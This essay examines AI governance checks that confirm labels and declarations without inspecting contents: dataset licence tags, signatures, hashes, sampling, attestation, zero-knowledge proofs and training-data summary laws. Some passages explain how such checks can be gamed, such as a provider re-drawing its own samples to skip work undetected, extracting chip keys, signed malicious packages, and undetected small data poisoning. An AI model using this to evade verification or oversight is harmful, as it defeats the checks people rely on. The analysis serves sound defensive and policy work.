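# Safety checks that verify labels and metadata instead of actual contents

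## What a label check tests and what it leaves untested

Regulators, customers and online platforms often judge an AI system by what someone has stated about it, such as a dataset's licence tag, a developer's report of a model's test score or the computing power behind it, or a company's certificate. Confirming that such a statement exists takes seconds. Finding out whether it is true means examining the dataset, model or company itself, which is slower and more expensive and often requires the owner's permission. Much of AI governance therefore checks only that the statement exists.

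A company that wants only freely reusable data might run an automated filter over thousands of datasets on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models and datasets. If a dataset's page has the tag "MIT", the name of a short software licence that lets anyone reuse a work, the filter matches the tag against a list of approved licences and lets the dataset through without opening a single file. The tag is a metadata field in the header of the dataset's description page. The permission itself is in the licence text, and it holds only for people who pass on that text and a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined repositories with tags of this kind and found that more than 95% of the datasets and models lacked the full licence text.

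A *declaration* is a statement about an artefact or an activity, such as a tag, a form, a report or a score. A *label check* tests whether a declaration exists, is complete or carries a valid signature, but not whether it is true. A *content check* examines the data, model, chip, file or conduct that the declaration describes. These are working terms, not established ones. The literature mostly speaks of verification and makes different distinctions. For example, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "verification" from "assessment", both of which involve looking at contents. It uses "verification" for confirming or refuting a specific claim, such as that a developer trained a given model on a given dataset, and "assessment" for finding out what the training data was.

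### True, bound and complete

A declaration can pass a label check and still be false, belong to some other artefact, or leave things out.

An obvious failure is a false label. If someone copies ten thousand newspaper articles and uploads them as a dataset tagged "MIT", the filter produces the same result as it would for an honest upload, even though the uploader never held the rights and so could not license the articles.

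A failure of *binding* is less obvious, because the declaration may be accurate about a different artefact. Binding ties a declaration to one particular artefact, so that nobody can move it to another unnoticed. Inspectors may correctly find nothing harmful or copyrighted in a dataset, but as Reuel and colleagues point out, the developer may have trained the model on a different one. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) defines a claim about a system as bound if a later party can reliably get from the system's name back to the exact configuration that someone evaluated, and unbound if not. An unbound claim may be true of some system, but a user cannot tell whether it is the one in use. Names of hosted models routinely fail this test. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites Google's documentation for one of its cloud services, which says that an auto-updated model name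 always points to the latest stable version. A safety result that Google published under that name in spring may describe a model that the name no longer points to in autumn.

Checking the entries on a list also doesn't reveal what the list omits. A developer's summary of training data might list forty datasets, describe each accurately and refer to the right files, but omit a forty-first that the developer took from a pirate library. Even a thorough inspector who works through the list will find no error in it.

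Coverage is the hardest of these to test because the checker needs an independent estimate of the total, which can exist for computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors confirm the entries, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The argument works because inspectors can count chips and hours separately from the register, but nobody has a comparable count of all the text a company has ever downloaded.

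### Five strengths of check

Checks differ in how much of this they settle. From weakest to strongest:

1. The declaration is present.
2. Someone has signed it.
3. A hash binds it to one artefact.
4. A checker tests a sample of the contents.
5. A checker examines all the contents, or repeats the computation.

Presence catches people who forgot to fill in the form, and little else.

A *digital signature* is a cryptographic mark that shows which key approved a file or statement, and that the file or statement has not changed since. The signer computes the mark with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025), signatures protect against tampering on the way to the user and against impostors who publish under someone else's name. They do not protect against a signer who lies. If a developer signs the sentence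 "this dataset contains no personal data" and the dataset is full of medical records, the signature is valid and remains so after the lie is discovered. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, make the same point about signed logs of AI agents' work, and add that a signature does not show that the signer included every relevant fact. A signature is even weaker evidence when the signer is also the party under suspicion. For example, a company might sign a receipt with each answer to certify which model produced it, but Song (2026) observes in *FlashProve-Next* that this receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer hopes to detect.

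A signing process can work correctly and still sign something harmful. SLSA (2026), the project whose standard governs signed records of where software comes from, wrote that "a signed artifact is not necessarily a trustworthy one." In May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious software packages, each with a cryptographically valid record of this kind. The records named the correct source and build process because the attackers had got their own code to run inside that process.

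A *hash* is a short number computed from a file, and changing even one comma in the file changes the hash. With modern hash functions, finding a second file with the same hash is impractical. A developer can therefore tie a signed test report to a specific model by including the hash of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone with a copy of the weights can recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the report. A match doesn't show that the report is correct, though, and customers of a hosted model can't make the comparison because they never receive the weights.

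### How far a sample goes

With sampling, someone finally looks inside. Suppose a fraction *f* of the items in a collection carry false labels, and a checker picks *n* of them at random and inspects each. One random item is sound with probability 1 − *f*. All *n* are sound with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The checker therefore finds at least one false label with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

For *f* = 5% and *n* = 59 this comes to 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. The formula does not include the size of the collection, so 59 inspections work as well for ten million files as for ten thousand. The number needed rises as false labels become rarer. For the same 95% chance, a checker needs 299 inspections if 1% of labels are false and nearly 3,000 if 0.1% are. Sampling is good at exposing a careless or dishonest labeller but close to useless for finding one dangerous file in a million. This limit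 matters for training data because, as Reuel and colleagues note, an existing method for proving what a model learned from can miss small additions of harmful data that are enough to plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

The formula also assumes that the checker chooses the sample, that the collection is complete, and that inspectors recognise every false label they examine, which they rarely do. If they miss half of those labels, a 5% rate of false labels is as hard to detect as a 2.5% rate would be with perfect inspection, and the number of inspections needed rises from 59 to 119.

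Who draws the sample can matter more than any of this. Song's system for proving which model answered a request uses the same formula, with *f* as the faulty share of the computation. The provider draws its own sample by a fixed public rule, and could secretly start again until it got a sample that missed the faults. Song allows for about 2^64 such attempts and still requires the overall chance of a successful cheat to be below one in a trillion. This takes 315 samples to catch a provider that gets half of the computation wrong, and 2,073 to catch one that gets a tenth wrong. The guarantee doesn't cover faulty shares below the chosen threshold, so at the default setting a provider could skip just under half of the work on every response and still pass.

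### Repeating the work, or proving it

The strongest check inspects all the contents or repeats the work. For software, SLSA describes independent "rebuilders" who build a package from the same source on their own machines. If the build is reproducible, a clean rebuild will not match a tampered original. Scher and Thiergart propose something similar for AI training, in which inspectors re-run parts of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it. Few owners of a valuable model would agree to that readily, and the data centre would take a lot of work to build. Two technologies offer a way to confirm a computation without revealing its secrets.

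A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor that runs code privately. It is useful for checking because it supports *attestation*, in which hardware produces a signed report about what it is or what software it is running. *πCreds* (2026) describes the steps. The manufacturer puts a signing key into the chip. The chip measures the code it has loaded, in effect by hashing it, and signs the measurement along with the output. A distant party then tests the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurement with that of the code it expected. If both match, the party knows which program ran on a genuine chip. These checks don't show whether the program is any good, whether the input data was what the operator described, or what the operator's other machines were doing. The slowdown is small for many language-model workloads, but the distant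 party has to trust the manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that current designs gave up resistance to physical attack to keep the overhead low, and *πCreds* reports that extracting the signing key from a chip is practical and voids the guarantee completely.

The other is the *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. It does not require trusting a chip maker. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the intended use, in which a provider commits to a model, much as it would by publishing a hash, and then proves for each response that this model produced it. FlashProve, the prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as normal operation, according to *Anthropic open-sources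 FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). It is still much faster than the earlier zkLLM, which ran on an older chip. *Sable* (2026), a paper on another proof system, reports 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token for FlashProve, against about 30 picoseconds per parameter and token for zkLLM. Such a proof shows that the committed model gave the answer, but not that the model is safe or is the one that safety testers examined. The proof is relevant to those questions only if someone ties the test report to the same commitment.

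### What a check costs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) loosely estimates that an audit of a leading AI company costs $300,000 to $600,000 if the auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, and $1 million or more if they rely mainly on direct evidence. It puts the cost of continuous access at several million dollars a year.

Giving a checker access to secrets can be a bigger obstacle than paying the fee. Reuel and colleagues report that one published method for proving what data a model learned from would have the developer give the checker the training data, the weights and the code. Content checks also reduce other people's privacy, because training data and user logs contain details of their private lives and every check adds a reader. Delay is another obstacle, because a developer may have replaced the model by the time an audit of several months ends.

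False alarms are easy to underestimate. If inspectors wrongly flag 1% of sound items, 59 inspections of a flawless collection have about a 45% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and someone has to investigate each one.

The last drawback is *residual trust*, which is what a checker must still take on faith after the check has passed. Attestation requires trust in the chip maker and the machine's custodian, while a licence tag requires taking everything on faith. Reducing one of these drawbacks can make another worse. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the technical methods they survey need years of development, but that physical access, such as inspectors in the data centre, can often substitute for them. A government in a hurry could therefore accept more intrusive inspections instead of waiting for cryptographic methods.

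### The case for label checks

Even so, label checks take little effort, and they scale to collections too large for any institution to open every model. Hugging Face held 1,922,385 models when Jewitt and colleagues queried it in August 2025, and a program can read the tags on all of them. For low-stakes uses, where most declarations are honest and an error does little harm, reading the tag may be sensible.

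Label checks also create a statement that someone can answer for. A developer who publishes nothing about its training data is hard to catch in a falsehood, but once it signs a specific claim, courts, customers and journalists have something to test. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, an early and much broader treatment of the problem, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked AI developers for such "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be likely or unlikely, and for which others can hold the developer to account. They objected that developers' claims were often too vague for anyone to assess. An inspector cannot check, for example, "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests". A form that requires a number, a date and a file name produces a claim precise enough for someone else to check, even if the office that collects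 it never looks further. Brundage and colleagues also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

But the argument from liability depends on the chance that a false declaration might be discovered. If nobody ever opens the files and no employee talks, a developer can sign a false declaration without risk. A modest number of random content checks would make every false declaration riskier, including those that nobody inspects.

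## Licence tags on training datasets

Uploaders choose the licence tags for their datasets on Hugging Face. *Dataset Cards*, Hugging Face's guide for uploaders, tells them to pick a licence from a standard list of keywords. The licence then appears on the dataset's page, and visitors can filter datasets by their metadata. The guide describes no step at which anyone compares the keyword with the data. On GitHub, a website for sharing software, a program compares the project's licence file with a short list of known licences to produce the label, according to GitHub's *Licensing a repository*. A GitHub label therefore shows at least that a licence file exists, though GitHub offers the information "as-is" and without warranty.

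*The Dataset Catalog* of the AI Alliance, a consortium of companies and research institutions, filters datasets by licence tag. In October 2025 its compilers could query the metadata of about 493,000 Hugging Face datasets. They discarded 370,000 because the metadata named no licence. Another 11,000 linked to licence pages that did not exist, and the compilers worked out which licence most of those uploaders had meant. About 95,000 datasets with open licences went into the catalogue. Nearly every decision depended on a single line of metadata, and the compilers warn that they do not yet check whether the metadata match the data.

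A licence tag also does not replace the licence text and copyright notice that users must pass on. If the uploader never supplied them, the next user has nothing to pass on. Reuse may then fall outside the licence, and ordinary copyright would apply.

### The permissive-washing audit

A program can test whether the licence text is present. Jewitt and colleagues ran this test on whole supply chains, each made up of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that runs the model. They use "permissive washing" to mean a permissive label without the documents that make it usable.

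The researchers took all 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, kept the 148,729 that at least one user had "liked", and added the older models these were derived from. They then read the metadata field that lists a model's training datasets, and matched 10,193 of the 12,514 names they found to actual datasets. To find applications, they searched GitHub for each model's name and parsed the Python files, keeping only projects whose code loaded the model. After they dropped projects with no "stars" from other users and incomplete chains from dataset to model to application, 124,278 chains remained. These contained 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

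The licence test covered the 28,724 chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had one of three permissive licences: MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. The researchers downloaded every file whose name suggested legal content, such as LICENSE, NOTICE or README. They then ran ScanCode, which compares text with an index of more than 32,000 licence texts and variants. They counted a licence text as present if ScanCode matched at least 90% of it.

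| | Number tested | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GitHub applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked the text of the licence named in their tag. The most-followed organisations on the site did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from fifteen of them, seven had both documents, and none of Google's 116 did. The researchers' shortcut of choosing files by name cannot explain these results. In a comparison with full scans of 1,089 repositories, it missed every licence in 15% of the applications but in only 1.4% of the datasets.

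The table slightly exaggerates the gap between the two websites in GitHub's favour, however, because the researchers took a dataset's or model's licence from its tag but an application's licence from its files. An application with no licence in its files therefore could not enter the permissive group. Of all the applications in the 124,278 chains, 39.8% had no licence file, compared with 96.5% of datasets, so the gap is still real.

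Jewitt and colleagues also checked whether models and applications kept the copyright notices from the few complete licences. They found the training dataset's notice in the model's files in 16 of 58 cases, or 27.59%. Applications kept the notice of the model they used in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75%. With only 58 cases, the percentage for models could easily be ten points off in either direction. They searched only for literal matches, so a reworded notice counted as missing.

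All these chains depend on what developers chose to declare. Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face list any training dataset, and the website treats the field as optional. Developers who fill it in may be more or less careful about licences than the rest, and Jewitt and colleagues do not speculate about which is true.

A missing licence file may do little harm. A researcher who tags data she collected herself "MIT" but forgets the licence file would have trouble persuading anyone that she meant to forbid reuse. Jewitt and colleagues, who stress that they are not lawyers, describe the legal position as ambiguous. The scan can also miss real violations. Someone who uploads pirated books can include the whole MIT licence with his own name as copyright holder, and ScanCode will detect no problem.

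### Missing licences, wrong licences and borrowed material

Researchers disagree about what a developer may do with a dataset that has no licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the default rule of copyright, under which the creator keeps all rights. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) argues that a creator who states no terms has imposed no conditions, so a developer can often treat the data as commercially usable, depending on the country and how much risk the developer will accept. Following the default rule is safer for the developer.

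Hosting sites often don't show a dataset's licence even when one exists. Longpre and colleagues audited 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a task or to following instructions. Depending on the site, 69% to 72% of the entries on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (a website that links papers to their code and data) listed no licence. After annotators searched the original creators' papers and repositories for a licence on the data itself rather than the accompanying code, only 30% of the datasets still lacked one.

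A wrong licence does more damage than a missing one, because a filter lets it through. Longpre and colleagues judged the entry too permissive for 29% of the datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. Contributors had often mistaken the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. Those percentages include restricted datasets whose entries showed no licence, which a filter would have rejected anyway. Someone who filters by tag has more use for knowing how often a commercial-use tag is right. In the audit, Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as commercially usable, and the creators of 176 of them (38%) had allowed commercial use. Another 122 (26%) were for non-commercial or academic use only, and the annotators found no data licence for the remaining 164.

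A filter would thus have been right less than 40% of the time. The 122 figure may be somewhat too high, because the audit treats as a non-commercial licence OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competitors. Lawyers dispute whether those terms bind people who did not generate the output themselves.

A tag can also be accurate without covering the documents in the dataset. Several large collections of web text, including Dolma and FineWeb, have a licence called ODC-By. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) explains that this licence applies to the collection and not to the individual documents, whose authors keep their copyright. The compilers can license their work of compiling the collection, but not the newspaper articles in it. In an extreme case, Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated with an MIT label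 even though the person granting the licence had no rights to the books.

Careful annotation does not catch this problem either. Longpre and colleagues looked for the licence that each dataset's creator had chosen, and they acknowledge assuming that the creator had a copyright interest to license. Testing that assumption means analysing case by case where the data came from.

### How a non-commercial source becomes "Apache-2.0"

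Suppose a cooking website publishes 40,000 recipes, with readers' questions, under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. A student turns them into question-and-answer pairs and uploads the pairs to GitHub with her conversion script and an MIT licence, which she means to apply only to the script. A stranger copies the pairs to Hugging Face and copies "MIT" from the GitHub page into the licence field. A research group merges this dataset with sixty others and tags the result "Apache-2.0", as it does with everything it releases. A company fine-tunes a model on the merged dataset and gives the model the same tag.

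A start-up now needs a model for its paid meal-planning app. Its filter finds "Apache-2.0" on the model, and an employee who clicks through to the training data finds the same tag there. The restriction disappeared when the stranger mistook a software licence for a data licence, and nobody later traced the data back more than one step.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often licences conflict between datasets, the models that use them, and the applications that use those models. They collected metadata on 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, linked the popular models to about 136,000 GitHub projects, and checked each pair of licences against a compatibility matrix. They found conflicts in 17.5% of the links from a dataset to a model and 35.5% of the links from a model to an application. These included 2,620 links from a non-commercial dataset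 to a model with a permissive licence, and 8,980 from a non-commercial model to a permissively licensed application.

The 35.5% depends heavily on the choice of matrix. With the European Commission's matrix, the same step gives 3.2%. Most of the difference comes from licences written specially for AI models, which the Commission's matrix was not designed for. These licences forbid uses such as surveillance and typically require anyone who builds on the model to include the original terms. Applications that replaced such a licence with a permissive one make up 84.9% of the conflicts at this step, and without them the rate would be about 5%. Not all of these cases are violations, because an application's MIT licence covers the developer's own code, and an application that downloads the model when it runs may never distribute a copy of it. The figure is therefore better evidence that warnings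 get lost than that developers break licences. The estimate for datasets and models depends somewhat less on the matrix. It is 12.1% with the Commission's matrix, though a third matrix from an earlier study gives only 1.4%.

According to the same audit, choosing a better licence downstream would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. This would not help the meal-planning start-up, because the cooking website never gave its permission and a new tag on the model would not change that. The start-up would have to find another model or ask the website for permission.

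In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues followed licences along 232,270 complete chains from dataset to application. Permissive terms were kept 95.1% of the time, while every type of licence with stronger obligations was kept less than 7% of the time. The small and very popular language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache-2.0 tag and lists 21 training datasets. Nine have no declared licence, and three have share-alike terms, which require derivatives to keep the same conditions. The researchers found 1,656 applications that use the model.

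In 62.3% of the chains, at least one dataset, model or application had no declared licence. But 10% of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the links from a dataset without a licence to a model with one. The study covered 3,120 datasets, so that group contains at most 312. Establishing the true licence status of those datasets could therefore resolve most of the doubtful cases at this step, at least among popular models that declare their data.

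### Three ways to look behind the tag

The easiest check is a scan for licence files, as in the permissive-washing audit. Hugging Face could run one automatically whenever someone uploads a dataset. The scan checks only the licence documents in the repository, not the data. In the recipe example, it would flag the stranger's copy, which has a tag but no licence text, but it would pass the merged collection if the research group had included a proper Apache licence and a copyright notice.

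Tracing the sources takes more work, because someone has to find out what a dataset contains, where each part came from and on what terms, and then do the same for each source. Kim, Sohn and colleagues at LG AI Research built an AI agent for this (*Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, 2025). The agent searches the web for a dataset's sources and their licence terms, then repeats the search for each source until it finds no more. It scores each item on 18 legal criteria and gives the dataset the worst score on each criterion from anywhere in its ancestry. Of 2,852 datasets whose own terms allowed commercial use, only 605 (21%) still qualified for it after their sources were traced. The longest ancestry the agent found was 16 steps deep.

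The team also compared the agent with five lawyers on 216 popular datasets:

| | AI agent | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the correct list of sources | 81% | 64% |
| Overlap with the correct licence terms | 96% | 88% |
| Time per dataset | 53 seconds | 40 minutes |
| Cost per dataset | $0.29 | $207 |

The full study covered 17,429 datasets, models, tools and other sources. If each took as long as a test dataset, checking them all would cost about $5,000 with the agent and about $3.6 million with lawyers. Kim and colleagues were testing their own tool, and the agent's $0.29 per dataset covers only computer rental, not building the agent or the human labelling used to train it. Even with those costs included, the agent would be far cheaper for anyone with thousands of datasets to check.

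Accuracy is a bigger worry than price. One overlooked non-commercial source can reverse the verdict on a dataset, and with an overlap of 81%, the agent could miss many. The agent also depends on what people wrote down. It found licence terms for only 8,072 of the 17,429 items, mainly because the others had no terms online. In the recipe example, the agent can trace the data to the cooking website only if the student mentioned it.

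Even a complete trace ends with someone's claim that they had the right to license the material. Checking that claim is legal work, and for now mostly manual. Kandpal and colleagues did much of this work for the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of text that is either openly licensed or in the public domain. A program found web pages with a Creative Commons marker, but such a marker may apply only to a single photograph on the page. The team therefore examined the 1,000 largest websites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything. They also hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original material, and rejected whole sources whose licence information they did not trust. They warn that the collection may still contain some wrongly licensed text.

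Books are harder. According to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, a 2025 paper that discusses the same project, deciding whether a book is in the public domain is complex in one country and harder across several.

The Common Pile team kept the work manageable by judging publishers instead of documents. The alternative is to check a random sample of documents. If a lawyer spent as long on each document as Kim's lawyers spent on one dataset, checking 59 would cost about $12,000. If one document in twenty had a false licence and the lawyer recognised every false licence in the sample, the chance of finding at least one would be 95%, by the sampling formula given earlier. The owner would still not know which of the unchecked documents to remove.

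### Whether training needs a licence at all

Some developers would reply that none of this matters for training. A developer who doesn't need permission to use a work can generally disregard a licence's conditions. Some countries exempt text and data mining from copyright, and American developers rely on fair use, a defence that allows certain copying without the owner's consent.

American courts have so far decided case by case whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. Jewitt and colleagues recount in the permissive-washing paper that the court in *Kadrey v. Meta* accepted Meta's fair-use defence on the evidence before it. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the court rejected the defence of a company whose product arguably competed with the source of its training data. The defendant has to prove fair use, which is expensive even for those who succeed, so it is cheaper to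 rely on a documented licence.

The fair use argument is strong for training, but it does not cover everything else people do with datasets. It might protect the company that fine-tuned a model on the recipes, but it is much less likely to protect the stranger who republished all 40,000. People who redistribute a dataset, or ship an application that contains a model, generally depend on the licence, and courts in the United States and France have enforced the conditions of open-source licences.

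Licence tags also do not record how a developer obtained its copies, which was the source of liability in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and Jewitt and colleagues report that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. A developer who relies on fair use may be able to skip much of the licence reading, but still has to trace where the copies came from.

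## Published summaries of training data

Few leading developers publish their training data, so anyone tracing the sources of a model's text and images has to start with the developer's own description. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers to publish one since 1 January 2026, and Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has required one for newly released general-purpose models since August 2025.

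### What the two laws require

AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems, including free ones, that Californians can use and that have been released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Their developers must post a "high-level summary" of the training datasets on their websites. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the twelve topics the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. Several topics need little more than a yes or no, so a developer that copied a million novels and one that used a single copyrighted photograph could both truthfully answer that their datasets include copyrighted material.

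The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, published a six-page template for the required summaries in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its three sections. The first covers the provider, the model and the broad kinds of data. The second covers the sources, with separate parts for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data and other sources. The third covers how the provider respected limits on text and data mining and removed illegal content. For scraped websites, the template requires only the top 10% of domains by amount of content, and fewer from small companies. A provider can therefore complete the form correctly and still leave out most of the websites it used. Models released before August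 2025 need no summary until August 2027.

Neither law requires anyone to compare the answers with the data. Recital 108 of the AI Act says that the AI Office should monitor whether providers have met the duty "without verifying or proceeding to a work-by-work assessment" of the data for copyright compliance. The Office can still investigate a summary it suspects is false, and it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. California's law is weaker. It assigns no agency to enforce it and has no audit provisions (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*). The state's attorney general would probably have to sue under California's general unfair competition law, which has a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation.

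### The European summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues searched for every summary published under the European template by mid-January 2026. They looked first at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no summaries, although many large providers had released updated models since the template came out. They found four labelled summaries from smaller organisations and a Microsoft document for its Phi-4 model that resembled the template but did not mention the law.

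The researchers broke the template into 242 questions, such as whether the summary names the provider and whether it gives the provider's contact details. One evaluator scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, and a second reviewed the scores. Important questions carried more weight. The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade reflects how easily a reader can find and understand the information.

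| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft's document lost points for missing sections and evasive answers. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, the company replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

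The framework includes a score for correctness, but no step in the procedure compares a document with the training data. A false answer could raise a grade, because the evaluators leave out questions that do not apply. For example, a developer that scraped millions of websites but denied it would avoid most of the 46 questions about scraping. Bria AI, which reports training only on licensed data, had little to disclose and scored 100% in every section about data. A false report could have earned the same scores, though nothing suggests that Bria AI's is false.

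Even an honest developer may be unable to summarize all of its model's training data, as the Bielik summary illustrates. SpeakLeash made Bielik by fine-tuning a Mistral model, and the researchers found no summary from Mistral. SpeakLeash can describe the data it added, but it has no obvious way to find out what data the original model was trained on.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had demanded information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright compliance, but did not name the companies. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026),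 a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that more than thirty providers received requests, and that the copyright requests went especially to those that had neither joined voluntary talks with the Office nor published a training summary. If that is right, some providers still had not published a summary a year after the duty to do so began.

If the AI Office requests information, it gets more declarations from the provider, though a provider that gives misleading answers risks a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can go further and commission independent evaluations of a model with access to its source code. Scrutiny of training summaries may have to wait. Borak's *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026) reported before enforcement began that the Office was expected to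 tackle safety and security first. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

### California's first summaries and xAI v. Bonta

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries under AB 2013. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI also says it began collecting data around 2018. An illustrator cannot tell from this summary whether OpenAI used her drawings.

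Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 to block the state's AI training data law. The next day it posted a limited summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the company argued that fuller compliance would destroy the value of its secrets. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and xAI counts its choice of datasets and its cleaning methods as property. On appeal, it added that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

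On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had argued only in general terms and had not alleged that it used datasets its competitors lacked or that its data-cleaning methods were distinctive.

The company's free-speech argument came closer to succeeding. It contends that the law compels it to speak and should have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling public interest and a rule narrowly fitted to it. Bernal applied a more lenient test, holding that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. He gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it. But he wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning on this point, and that further evidence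 might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. For now, he rejected the argument that the law is too vague because it doesn't define "dataset", noting that xAI used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime. California's lawyers defend it partly by stressing how little detail it requires. That is a sensible answer to the trade-secret argument, but a general description that reveals few secrets also gives outsiders very little to check.

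### Three gaps

Shen and colleagues compare summaries of AI training data with the nutrition labels on American food, which advocates of disclosure often cite as a model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it secured only two court injunctions over misleading labels. The agency had laboratories and scientists and could buy the products in shops, while a regulator of AI summaries has few AI experts and usually no access to the data.

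They call this the *enforcement gap* and argue that the incentives make it worse. A developer that admits using a pirate library gives copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A developer that leaves the library out risks a much smaller penalty under AB 2013. Private lawsuits add little pressure. A novelist could not sue under California's unfair competition law merely because a developer trained on her book. She would have to show that she lost money because the developer did not disclose this, and even then she could not collect a civil penalty.

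The *specification gap* lies between what a law is meant to achieve and the information it demands. Shen and colleagues arrange disclosure by how much access it gives:

| Level | What the developer provides | What someone could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Facts about the datasets and where they came from | Whether the developer reports using personal data |
| Membership queries | A yes or no for any work submitted | Whether the data includes a particular novel |
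| Partial access | Some datasets, or a sample | Whether the data is representative, if the sample is large and random |
| Full access | All the data | Any of these, with enough time |

AB 2013 and the European template require developers only to describe their training data. A person who wants to know whether her medical history is in the data needs at least a membership query, which searches the data for a particular record, and Shen and colleagues find no current policy that requires one. Even with a query, she would have to trust the developer's answer, because the developer runs the search and nobody else can repeat it without the data.

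An accurate summary may still change nothing, a problem called the *impact gap*. Consumers may not understand it, or may have no alternative if every good model learned from the same websites. Developers can also comply in ways that make the information useless. When US law began requiring labels for sesame, manufacturers reported it in food more often, because they are less likely to be punished for overreporting an allergen than for missing one. A developer could similarly declare that its data "may include" copyrighted works and personal information, which almost any developer that trains on web data could truthfully say.

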